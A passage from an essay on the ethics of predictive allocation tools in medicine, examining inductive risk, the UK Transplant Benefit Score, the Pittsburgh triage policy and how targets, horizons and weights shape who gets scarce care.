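Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant. Many, including Richard Hare, think he found a rule of logic, which Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up as "No-Ought-From-Is". Others think he was making a narrower point about where moral ideas come from. On this reading, people first learn to tell virtue from vice through feelings of approval and disapproval, and can then draw moral conclusions from facts.

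Survival forecasts alone cannot determine who should receive intensive care. A doctor who already disapproves of wasting beds can go straight from a forecast to a decision, but the disapproval did not come from the forecast. Moral claims may do more than express feelings, and there may be a true answer about what is fair, but survival forecasts would still not contain that answer.

Applying a rule consistently does not settle which rule to use either. Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, imagine a triage algorithm that always puts White patients first. It is fair in the minimal sense that it applies the same rule to every case, but the rule itself is unfair.

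### The cost of a wrong forecast

The argument so far has treated forecasts as plain facts, but the American philosopher Richard Rudner thought that even a factual conclusion depends on values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he starts from the point that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

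A triage tool can wrongly predict death, so that a patient who would have lived loses the bed, or wrongly predict survival, so that the bed goes to someone who dies anyway. Let *p* be the predicted chance of death in the bed, *R* the harm of refusing a patient whom the bed would have saved, and *W* the harm of giving the bed to a patient who dies in it. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *R* for refusal and *p* × *W* for admission, so refusal does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a wrongful refusal is nine times worse, the cut-off is 90%. A patient with a predicted mortality of 70% would be refused under the first valuation and admitted under the second.

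One objection is that the tool need only report the 70% and let doctors weigh it. Doctors do seem to weigh such numbers. In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues found that an algorithm's risk estimates influenced referrals but did not replace doctors' own views of how serious missing a cancer is compared with referring too many people.

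Rudner anticipated the objection and replied that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which also requires judging that the evidence is good enough. This reply is weak because a scientist could also report the uncertainty around that number. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

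Douglas (2000) gives a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointing to choices that scientists make long before they report a result. Her main case is a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Classifying borderline slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy could lead to public harm. The officials who later read the totals cannot weigh those risks because they never see the borderline slides.

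Triage data involve similar choices. Wunsch and colleagues calculated SOFA scores from each patient's first measurements after admission, then from the worst measurements in the first 24 hours. Using the worst measurements changed the scores of 60% of patients and raised the share in New York's lowest-priority group from 8.9% to 11.3%, nearly a thousand more admissions. The team also treated missing measurements as normal, a common practice that can make patients look healthier than they are. A doctor who sees only the final score cannot correct for either choice.

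*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the point to how researchers interpret a model's test results. If they overestimate how predictable people's futures are, officials may fund algorithms that fail the people they should help, and if they underestimate it, officials may miss a chance to make policy more effective.

In Douglas's view, values matter only in deciding how much evidence to require, given the harm each mistake would do. They do not count as evidence themselves, so a doctor's hope that a patient will live is no reason to predict that the patient will.

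Inductive risk depends on the possibility of error, so perfect forecasts would eliminate it, but the disagreement between standards would remain. Two planners could also agree that a wrongful refusal is nine times worse than a wasted bed while one wants to save the most lives and the other the most life-years. However, a planner's standard can affect how bad they consider a particular error. A planner who counts life-years will think it worse to refuse a 30-year-old by mistake than a 75-year-old. If designers build that view into a model, the standard shapes the forecast before anyone applies that standard to patients.

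### Disputes that data can end

Some disagreements that look moral rest on a mistaken belief about facts. Many writers assume that a hospital must choose between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with the records of 3,707 ventilator admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York. They simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients and compared five protocols with a lottery.

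| Protocol | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients | Extra life-years saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland (SOFA and severe other illnesses) | 8.5 | 423 |

The protocols that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too. The order of New York's and Maryland's protocols reverses between the two measures, but their life-year totals are too close to tell apart. A planner in Rochester who could not decide between saving lives and saving life-years would not have to choose, because putting the youngest first saved the most of both.

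The result depends on the simulation's assumptions that every patient without a ventilator dies and that ventilators are never moved from one patient to another. It would not carry over to ICU beds for patients who might well recover on a ward. The result also depends on the treatment. Herington and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which the same priority order again saved both the most lives and the most life-years, but that order put the oldest people first.

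The simulation did not settle other disputes. New York's protocol saved 16 more Black patients and 14 more White patients per thousand than a lottery would, while the age bands saved 102 more Black patients and 4 more White patients. Herington and colleagues suggest that choosing New York's protocol for the sake of equality would be "levelling down", since Black patients would lose far more than White patients would gain. Someone could accept all four numbers and still disagree, either because they think a triage rule should benefit each group equally or because they think it is wrong to rank patients by age at all.

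The choice of protocol affects fewer lives when the shortage is mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age bands saved only 2.9 more lives per thousand than New York's protocol. Herington and colleagues think the choice might then depend on simplicity, transparency and public acceptance.

### When the standards agree

Sometimes every standard under discussion favours the same patient. Suppose a 30-year-old will almost certainly die without a bed and will probably live for decades with one, while a 75-year-old has a good chance of recovering on an ordinary ward. The younger patient is sicker, would gain more and has lived fewer years. A doctor can therefore rely on the forecast to choose between them without knowing which of these considerations matters most.

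The decision still rests on a weak moral premise, that at least one of those considerations is the right basis for choosing. Someone who favours a lottery or order of arrival would reject it. Most doctors would probably accept it in a case this clear, so they could choose without first settling the theory.

Agreement between triage guidelines may be of little use in a severe shortage. In Wunsch and colleagues' study, 77% of admissions had the highest priority under New York's guidelines and 81% under White and Lo's, so at least 58% had the highest priority under both. But if there are too few ventilators for the patients in the top group, this agreement does not show which of them should go without one.

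### Could fairness be something measurable?

A deeper objection holds that a forecast can include a claim about fairness. Naturalists in ethics believe that moral properties are natural properties that science can study. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong. If fairness in triage were the same thing as a natural quantity, such as life-years gained, a forecast of life-years would also be a forecast of fairness. Anyone who accepted the forecast and still preferred a lottery would be making a factual mistake.

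It is hard to show that fairness is that quantity. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by analysing samples that people already agreed were water. Researchers would need agreed examples of fair allocations to discover what fairness is in the same way. People do agree on some cases, and almost everyone thinks that nobody should get a bed by bribing the triage officer, but these cases fit nearly every standard. Where the standards conflict, people disagree about which allocations are fair. In a passage Manski quotes, Bentham called his own principle a "fundamental axiom", meaning a starting point for inquiry rather than a result.

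Another kind of naturalist could look to people's reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an interpretation of Hume on which calling a character trait good means that a suitable observer would approve of it. If fairness works the same way, surveys could provide evidence about it. But researchers would first have to decide who counts as a suitable observer, and the surveys would measure people's judgments rather than patients' survival. Naturalism could therefore be true even though no survival model can determine the standard. Rudner himself called for a "science of ethics" and expected that getting it properly started would take many generations.

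### Hammer or measuring tape

The German philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (2023) that people often cannot tell whether a standard is just until they have measured what it does. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to a hammer, a tool for achieving human goals, which may suggest that people should first settle what is fair and then build a tool to carry it out. Heinrichs thinks this picture leaves out the importance of measuring a standard's effects when judging whether it is fair.

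Leaving a characteristic out of an allocation procedure does not stop it from affecting the results, because other information can stand in for it. This is an objection to the idea that a procedure is fair if it relies only on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, which is part of a well-known approach called accountability for reasonableness.

Heinrichs illustrates this with kidney transplants in the United States. The original policy aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life-years from each donated kidney. A transplant tends to last longer if the donor's tissue closely matches the recipient's, so the policy gave weight to matching. Most donors were White, and some tissue types are more common in some populations than in others, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. The policy did not mention ethnic background, and each step had a medical reason. A reformed policy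 gave less weight to matching, which narrowed the gap but meant that the kidneys produced less health than they could have.

People who believed that kidneys should go where they do the most good, and that ethnic background should not affect access, might have thought the original policy met both aims. Measuring its effects showed that it did not, which gave them a reason to revise it. For Heinrichs, this is why a tool can be used to measure a policy's effects as well as to carry it out.

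Heinrichs makes a similar point about NarxCare, American software that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs. It uses facts such as how many doctors a patient sees and how far the patient travels. Doctors who relied on it to decide on prescriptions could deny them to patients who lived far from specialists or needed several of them. Heinrichs suggests that the same software could instead have been used to identify people who face unusual obstacles to getting care.

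The kidney case is a good objection to treating a standard as finished before anyone has tried it out, but it does not refute the argument that forecasts alone cannot select one. The kidney figures were a reason for reform only to people who also believed that ethnic background should not affect access. A planner who cared only about total health could have accepted the same figures and kept the policy. The figures also did not determine the remedy, since planners could have kept the weight on matching and tried to recruit more donors of colour.

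Heinrichs writes that AI tools can show what effects different principles would have, but not which principles are just. He makes a similar point about a method that calculates how much effort each person would need to overturn an algorithm's decision, where the claim that fairness requires equal effort is an additional moral claim.

He adds a third role for an allocation tool, besides forecasting outcomes and applying a chosen rule. It can compare the effects of several rules before anyone adopts one. This matters because people often hold conflicting principles without knowing it, as with the kidneys, or worry about a conflict that is not supported by the facts, as with lives and life-years in Rochester.

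Researchers are now building tools to measure how triage strategies perform. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs eight ventilator strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served, on the records of 2,365 patients from New York City's first COVID-19 surge. Unlike the Rochester simulation, it reassesses patients each day and can move ventilators between them.

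Heinrichs warns that measuring tools can be distorted because people chose what was worth measuring in a society that did not represent everyone equally. Walsh and colleagues had to choose what to measure before they could compare anything. They made survival the main outcome, with efficient ventilator use and social disparities as secondary outcomes. They also assumed that patients who were refused a ventilator, or lost one, would die. In separate checks, they assumed instead that some of these patients who had actually survived would still live.

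## Deciding what the tool should predict

Before training a predictive model, developers have to choose its target, the outcome it will predict. Death in hospital is a common target because hospitals record it for every patient. The choice of target also determines what can count in a patient's favour. For example, even an accurate model of survival to discharge cannot guide a planner who wants to save the most life-years, because it does not predict how long patients will live after they leave hospital.

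Suppose a hospital gives its one free bed to the one of the four invented patients with the highest score from a model. D would get the bed if the model predicted death without intensive care, B if it predicted survival with intensive care, and C if it predicted survival benefit. By choosing what the model predicts, the hospital chooses whether to favour the sickest patient, the one with the best prognosis or the one with the most to gain, even if it sees this as a technical choice.

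The choice of target rules out any standard that depends on something the model does not predict, but it still leaves planners with more than one standard to choose from. For example, they can put patients with a high risk of death at the front or the back of a queue, as the uses of the MELD and SOFA scores show.

### Forecasting what would have happened

*When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) was written in the first months of COVID-19, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Kent and colleagues argue that a utilitarian planner needs to know the probability of benefit, which means comparing a patient's likely outcome with a ventilator and without one. Only one of those outcomes ever happens, and they consider the other "almost impossible" to forecast reliably without data from randomised trials. Few doctors would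 agree to withhold ventilators at random, as such trials would require.

Hospitals therefore use prognosis with treatment as a stand-in for benefit. This works only if every patient would die without treatment. That is a reasonable assumption for many patients who need a ventilator, but not for patients like B, who would probably recover on a ward.

Another shortcut is to exclude patients whose treatment would be futile. Kent and colleagues cite a definition by Lawrence Schneiderman and others, who would call a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. If the true chance of survival were 3%, 100 deaths in a row would occur only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a doctor who had seen 100 deaths in a row could be fairly confident that the chance was no higher than 3%. Kent and colleagues report that models of futility fall far short of this standard in almost all areas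 of medicine.

Past records can also make patients' chances of survival look worse than they are. Imagine 100 patients over 80, of whom 40 would survive with full treatment. Doctors who expect poor outcomes fully treat only 50 of them. Twenty of those 50 survive, but only five of the other 50 do. A model trained on these records would predict a survival rate of 25%. If a hospital used that prediction to refuse treatment, more patients would die, and the prediction would seem correct. Kent and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that care for COVID-19 was improving so quickly that data only a few months old could be misleading.

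They are less worried about whether the predicted probabilities are exactly right, because a tool allocating ten ventilators only has to identify the ten patients who should come first. That is true when the tool ranks patients by a single forecast, but survival benefit is the difference between two forecasts, and an error in either can change the order. Suppose one patient would live 500 days untreated and 1,500 days treated, while another would live 700 and 1,600. The first patient gains 1,000 days and the second gains 900. If a model puts the first patient's untreated survival at 650 days and is otherwise accurate, both forecasts still rank the two patients correctly, but the first patient's estimated gain falls to 850 days and the second patient gets the place.

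### When cost stands in for need

Designers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they train a model on a proxy, something easier to measure that is usually correlated with it. The best-known warning about this practice is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined commercial software that American health systems used to find patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

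The software predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues trained other models on the same kind of data with different targets. When the target was cost, 14% of the patients in the highest-priority group were Black, compared with 27% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions.

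Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this problem, because the error was using cost as a measure of need. Designers could make a similar mistake in intensive care. To identify the patients who most need a bed, they might train a model on who got one in the past. The model would then learn doctors' earlier admission decisions, including the bad ones, and would look accurate when tested against the same records.

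### Need, utility and benefit in the UK liver scheme

The United Kingdom's system for donor livers is unusual because its planners openly compared several targets before choosing. Until 2018, a donated liver went first to the local transplant centre, which usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, wanted a national scheme that would offer each liver to a named patient. Its presentation for transplant staff, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes the three targets it considered.

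Allocating a liver by *need* means giving it to the patient with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant. Allocating it by *utility* means giving it to the patient with the longest predicted survival after a transplant, and allocating it by *benefit* means giving it to the patient whose predicted survival would increase most with one. The charity British Liver Trust tells patients that all three goals matter but cannot be given equal weight, because "they would each pick a different person".

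Statisticians built survival models from data on patients who joined the waiting list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012. They then simulated how each rule would have distributed the livers of 629 donors in 2013, when 1,287 patients joined the list.

| Rule | Died on the list or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
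| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Patient-years include time on the waiting list as well as time after a transplant. Benefit came first on that measure and tied with need on the other, so the planners chose benefit. But they had settled the criteria before they compared the systems. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the working group set up in November 2013 was told to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Allocating by need directly serves the first aim, and benefit is defined in almost the same way as the second. Neither aim covers how long patients wait, how ill they feel while waiting or how the extra years are shared between young and old.

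NHS Blood and Transplant told staff that the new benefit-based scheme could save 45 more lives a year on the waiting list, but the table shows that the need rule would have saved the same number. The benefit rule gained 75 more patient-years than the need rule, or about three weeks for each patient who joined the list. Both rules did far better than the existing scheme, so either one would have brought most of the predicted improvement.

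### From two survival curves to one score

The formula that puts the benefit rule into practice is the Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient, one statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant of the particular liver on offer. Each prediction is a curve that starts at 100% and falls as the chance of still being alive declines. The area under a curve over five years is the time the patient can expect to live during those five years. The score is the area under the transplant curve minus the area under the waiting-list curve:

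Score = ∫₀⁵ *S*₁(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*₀(*t*) d*t*

Here *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive *t* years from now with the transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without it. The score cannot exceed five years, or 1,826 days. A patient expected to live 300 of those days without a transplant and 1,500 with one would score 1,200.

The scheme originally used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, but the policy in force since October 2025 uses 16 and six. The facts about the patient include age, type of liver disease, several blood results and, for those with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes. Because the donor affects the forecast, a patient's score changes with every liver. The software considers patients whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's and offers the liver to the one with the highest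 score, though doctors can decline it.

Many livers never go through this calculation. Those from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. Patients whose livers suddenly fail go on a super-urgent list with higher priority. Another list is for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions for which a survival forecast may be a poor guide to why someone needs a transplant. One patient on that list had an itch so severe that they could hardly sleep. The software sends 10% of the remaining livers to this list at random, and patients on it take their turn by waiting time.

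### Which facts may count

Once planners have chosen a target, a statistician can search for factors that predict it, but the tool doesn't have to use all of them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that being a hospital inpatient was a statistically significant factor in the models for patients without cancer. In May 2023, after a discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, the factor's weight was set to zero.

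Predictions of how patients will behave are more controversial. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) imagine two patients who each have twice the average chance of rejecting a new liver in the first year, one because their immune system is likely to attack it and the other because they are likely to stop taking the drugs that prevent rejection. If the aim is to get the most from scarce livers, the cause of the failure seems irrelevant, and Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues conclude that the two predictions do not differ in any ethically relevant way.

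Transplant teams already judge patients' likely behaviour when they decide who can join the list. UK guidelines tell them to select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to harmful drinking. The British Liver Trust's *Liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis* explains that some people with that disease will not be offered a transplant because their risk of drinking again is too high. Behaviour can also enter a score indirectly. The Transplant Benefit Score counts hepatitis C for patients with liver cancer. Because hepatitis C is partly a sign of past drug injection, a model may use it to predict future drug use without anyone intending that.

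The main objection is that a low score would penalise patients for something they have not done. Someone who dies without a transplant never gets the chance to take the drugs. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to hold patients responsible in advance, but they think the argument from benefit still holds, because society would save more lives by giving livers to people who will look after them, provided the predictions are accurate enough.

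Their comparison overlooks that a nurse who calls every week might get a forgetful patient to take the drugs, while doctors may be able to do little more about a harmful immune response. A forecast that someone will skip medication depends on how much help the patient gets. If inexpensive extra help would change the forecast, it is better to provide that help before taking away the patient's place.

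Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 adults in the UK. About 79% thought that liver allocation should take account of predicted adherence to medication, and 77% said the same of predicted drinking. Only 25% would count predicted criminality and 21% predicted contribution to society. All four predictions concern behaviour, so respondents accepted some behavioural predictions and rejected others. Adherence and drinking affect how long a transplanted liver will keep someone alive, whereas crime and contribution would make the patient's worth to other people a new target. In a separate question, 70% accepted lower priority for a patient because of predicted non-adherence, compared with 92% when the reason was not behavioural. The sample is small, but it suggests that a sizeable minority see a moral difference between behavioural and non-behavioural reasons, which the researchers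 did not.

### Deaths on the waiting list since 2018

The scheme started on 20 March 2018. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. Patients also survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse, so the scheme had not reduced deaths on the list merely by moving them to the months after surgery. Some of the researchers had designed or monitored the scheme.

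The longer record is more mixed. In the three years before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to the ninety-month review. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the change and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic probably explains some of the variation. Centres stopped offering livers to named patients for more than three months in 2020, and four of them temporarily closed to adult transplants the following winter.

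Even the early fall in deaths does not show that benefit was the right target. The scheme switched from allocating by need to allocating by benefit at the same time as it replaced local priority with a national list, and comparing deaths before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes. In the simulation, allocating by need prevented as many deaths as allocating by benefit.

### Age and the five-year horizon

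The liver scheme favoured older patients over younger ones, even though its score measures life gained. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Many people would expect such a score to favour the young, and Kent and colleagues expected forecasts to do so if planners valued each year of life equally.

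In 2024, researchers published a study of how the formula treats age. They combined records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data and calculated scores for patients of different ages. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, as measured by UKELD, a British severity score similar to MELD.

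| Median for each group | Ages 25 to 49 | Age 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, yet the older patients scored almost twice as high. Nearly all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant is similar in both groups because the formula caps it at 1,826 days (five years) and both are near that limit. A 30-year-old who would live another 35 years with a new liver gets about the same credit for survival after a transplant as a 65-year-old who would live another 12.

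The period over which a tool counts outcomes is its time horizon, and it can change who gets the bed. Among the four invented patients, A gains the most life-years when there is no limit. If the count stops after five years, A gains 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 life-years and C gains 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, so C gets the bed.

| Time horizon | A | B | C | D | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.75 | 1.7 | C |
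| 10 years | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.4 | C |
| 20 years | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | D |
| 30 years | 9.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 8.5 | A |
| No limit | 15.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 8.5 | A |

All four patients would live for more than five years if they survived, so a five-year count multiplies every survival benefit by the same number and ranks the patients by survival benefit alone. A planner who meant to save the most life-years would actually be saving the most lives, and might not notice. C keeps the bed with any horizon up to about 16 years, D gets it between about 16 and 28 years, and A gets it beyond that.

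The planners had a practical reason to use a short horizon. They lacked longer follow-up data when they set up the scheme, so a forecast of 20-year survival would have been largely guesswork. But stopping at five years is also a guess, because it gives later years of survival no weight in deciding who gets a liver.

Extending the horizon would not remove all of the older patients' advantage, because the formula also predicts that they will die about 600 days sooner without a transplant than younger patients with equally severe disease. Some difference is plausible, since older people are often frailer, but its size is harder to trust. Patients who get a transplant leave the waiting-list records, so nobody learns how long they would have lived without one. If centres used to rush their sickest young patients to surgery, the records of those still waiting would overstate how long young patients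 survive without a transplant. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data and limited follow-up could make the predictions of benefit less accurate.

In their results, older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even when their disease was too mild for them to join the list, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach the same score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant "no matter how ill". That may have been true for some patients under the score, but younger people could still get a liver through their local centre or the super-urgent list.

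### The defence, the patients and the official review

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. The scheme can also be defended on the grounds that death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after it began. If older patients die sooner without a transplant, making everyone wait equally long would cause more of them to die. A younger patient who waits an extra five months and then gets a liver has lost less than an older patient who dies waiting.

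This defence is strongest if the forecasts are right and death is the only serious harm of waiting. Seven patient organisations questioned both points in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), a joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list and that the scheme was not designed to equalise waiting times. But they argued that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and that longer records were now available.

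They also wanted the scheme to consider quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work by the second year and said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A survival curve would have counted those years the same as years in good health.

The groups asked for an independent check of the algorithm, a clear public account of it, and a review of how it weighs age. An independent check might find a mistake that everyone would want to correct, whatever they thought about fairness. Adding quality of life would change what the tool predicts, and people who agreed on every survival forecast could still oppose the change.

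The review committee went further than the patient groups had asked. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft report in September 2025, describes a proposal to replace the current approach with a score for need. The score would include quality of life and clinical facts beyond UKELD, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, a tool for calculating scores and a process for appeals. PSC Support backed the changes but wanted local centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had proved fair. Some of its members had depended on that local discretion.

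In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that the organisation's statisticians were examining what the recommendations would do. The committee had finished its work by December, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. NHS Blood and Transplant's official description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still includes the Transplant Benefit Score.

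In the original simulation, the need rule produced the same number of deaths as the benefit rule and only 1.4% fewer patient-years, so returning to need might do little harm. But the simulated rule ranked patients by expected survival alone, and the draft's idea of need is broader. The committee and PSC Support agreed that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting. Even with such a tool, someone would have to decide how many points to give for an itch that prevents sleep and how many for a high risk of dying within the year.

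## Setting weights and cut-offs between principles

Giving points for both an itch and a risk of death puts two different harms on one scale. A tool that follows more than one principle has to do something similar or rank the principles.

The Dutch guidelines for intensive care rank the principles. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* describes how doctors apply the guidelines step by step, using medical criteria, mainly meant to save the most lives, before any non-medical ones. In a strict ranking, a later principle matters only when patients tie on the earlier ones. A planner who put survival first and never rounded the forecasts would choose a patient whose chance of survival was half a percentage point higher over one who could gain 40 years of life.

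Of the 26 US state ventilator guidelines reviewed in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, 24 recommended a scoring system and 15 used the SOFA score. A score that combines principles requires deciding how to turn each principle into a number and how much that number should count (its weight). Adding up the points lets a large advantage on one principle make up for a small disadvantage on another.

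### How one weight changes the winner

Suppose a planner wants to count both survival benefit and life-years gained for the four invented patients. The two have different units, so the planner divides each by the highest value in the group, 0.55 for survival benefit and 15 for life-years. Both now run up to 1. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the score is:

Score = *w* × (survival benefit / 0.55) + (1 − *w*) × (life-years gained / 15)

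| Patient | Survival benefit, rescaled | Life-years, rescaled | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Patient A gets the bed if *w* is below about 0.58, and patient C gets it if *w* is above that, even though no patient's forecast has changed. A planner who thinks survival benefit matters "about as much" as life-years could defend either 0.5, which gives the bed to A, or 0.6, which gives it to C.

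D comes second on both measures but doesn't get the bed at any value of *w*. Under a weighted sum, a good all-round candidate can lose to others who do very well on one measure, so someone who wanted a compromise between the two principles would need a different kind of rule.

The rescaling matters as much as the weight, so a weight means little to anyone who does not also know the scale. If the planner divided life-years by 50 instead of 15, perhaps because a young patient might gain that many, the switch from A to C would come at a *w* of about 0.29, and C would now win at 0.5.

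### Points in the Pittsburgh policy

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) is a model policy for hospitals that run out of intensive care. A triage team, separate from the treating doctors, gives each patient a priority score, and patients with the lowest scores receive care first. The policy excludes nobody who would qualify for intensive care in normal times.

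1. **Predicted survival.** A patient gets 1 point if the risk of dying in hospital is below 25%, 2 points for 25% to 49%, 3 for 50% to 75% and 4 above that. The policy suggests a severity score called LAPS2 for the forecast, because SOFA had predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly and was miscalibrated for Black patients.
2. **Limiting illness.** A patient gets 4 more points if a clinician expects an end-stage condition to cause death within a year, even if the patient survives the acute illness. The policy's writers left out a list of such conditions so that nobody would apply it as a blanket judgment.
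3. **Deductions.** Frontline essential workers, including grocery clerks and bus drivers, lose a point. So do people who live in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, those rated 8 to 10 on a ten-point index of deprivation.
4. **Tie-breakers.** If two patients have the same score, the younger one goes first when the age difference is significant. Otherwise the team draws lots.
5. **Cut-off.** At least twice a day, hospital leaders decide which scores qualify for treatment. In a severe shortage, that might be only scores of 1 to 3.

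The policy gives a reason for each criterion but not for the size of the numbers, which imply some surprising trade-offs. For example, an essential worker with a 49% risk of death ties with another patient whose risk is 1%, and takes priority if clearly younger.

The four points for life-limiting illness outweigh any difference in the chance of surviving hospital. A patient with a 90% chance of leaving hospital alive but less than a year to live scores 5. A patient with a 20% chance and no such illness scores 4 and goes first. If all of them would die without intensive care, treating ten patients like the first would save nine, and treating ten like the second would save two. A planner might accept fewer survivors if they lived much longer, but the policy gives a patient with 3 years left the same priority as one with 30, to avoid penalising people whose disabilities or poverty shorten their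 lives. The policy could therefore save fewer life-years as well as fewer lives. If the two survivors in the second group lived only three more years each, they would gain six life-years in total, compared with up to nine for the first group.

Assuming no deductions, the four invented patients score as follows under the policy, with 1 point for B, 2 for C, and 3 each for A and D. B gets the bed, although B gains least from it. But the policy also lets hospitals group scores by colour, with 1 to 3 as red, 4 to 5 as orange and 6 to 8 as yellow. All four patients are then red. If staff treat everyone in a colour as tied, the youngest has priority, so A gets the bed.

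Both methods are reasonable, according to the policy. Using the full scale takes account of all the information in the score, while using the colours prevents small differences on a largely untested score from determining who lives. In this case, a hospital that chose a method for convenience would also be choosing between the patient with the best prognosis and the youngest patient.

### The American lung score

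Until March 2023, the US transplant system sorted lung candidates into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them by medical score only within each group. A lung could therefore go to a patient just inside that distance ahead of a much sicker patient just outside it. The new system gives each candidate a single score out of 100 for each donor. According to HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, the software multiplies the candidate's rating on each attribute, from 0 to 100%, by that attribute's weight and adds up the results.

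The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US allocation policy, has already changed the weights once. Its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the old and new weights.

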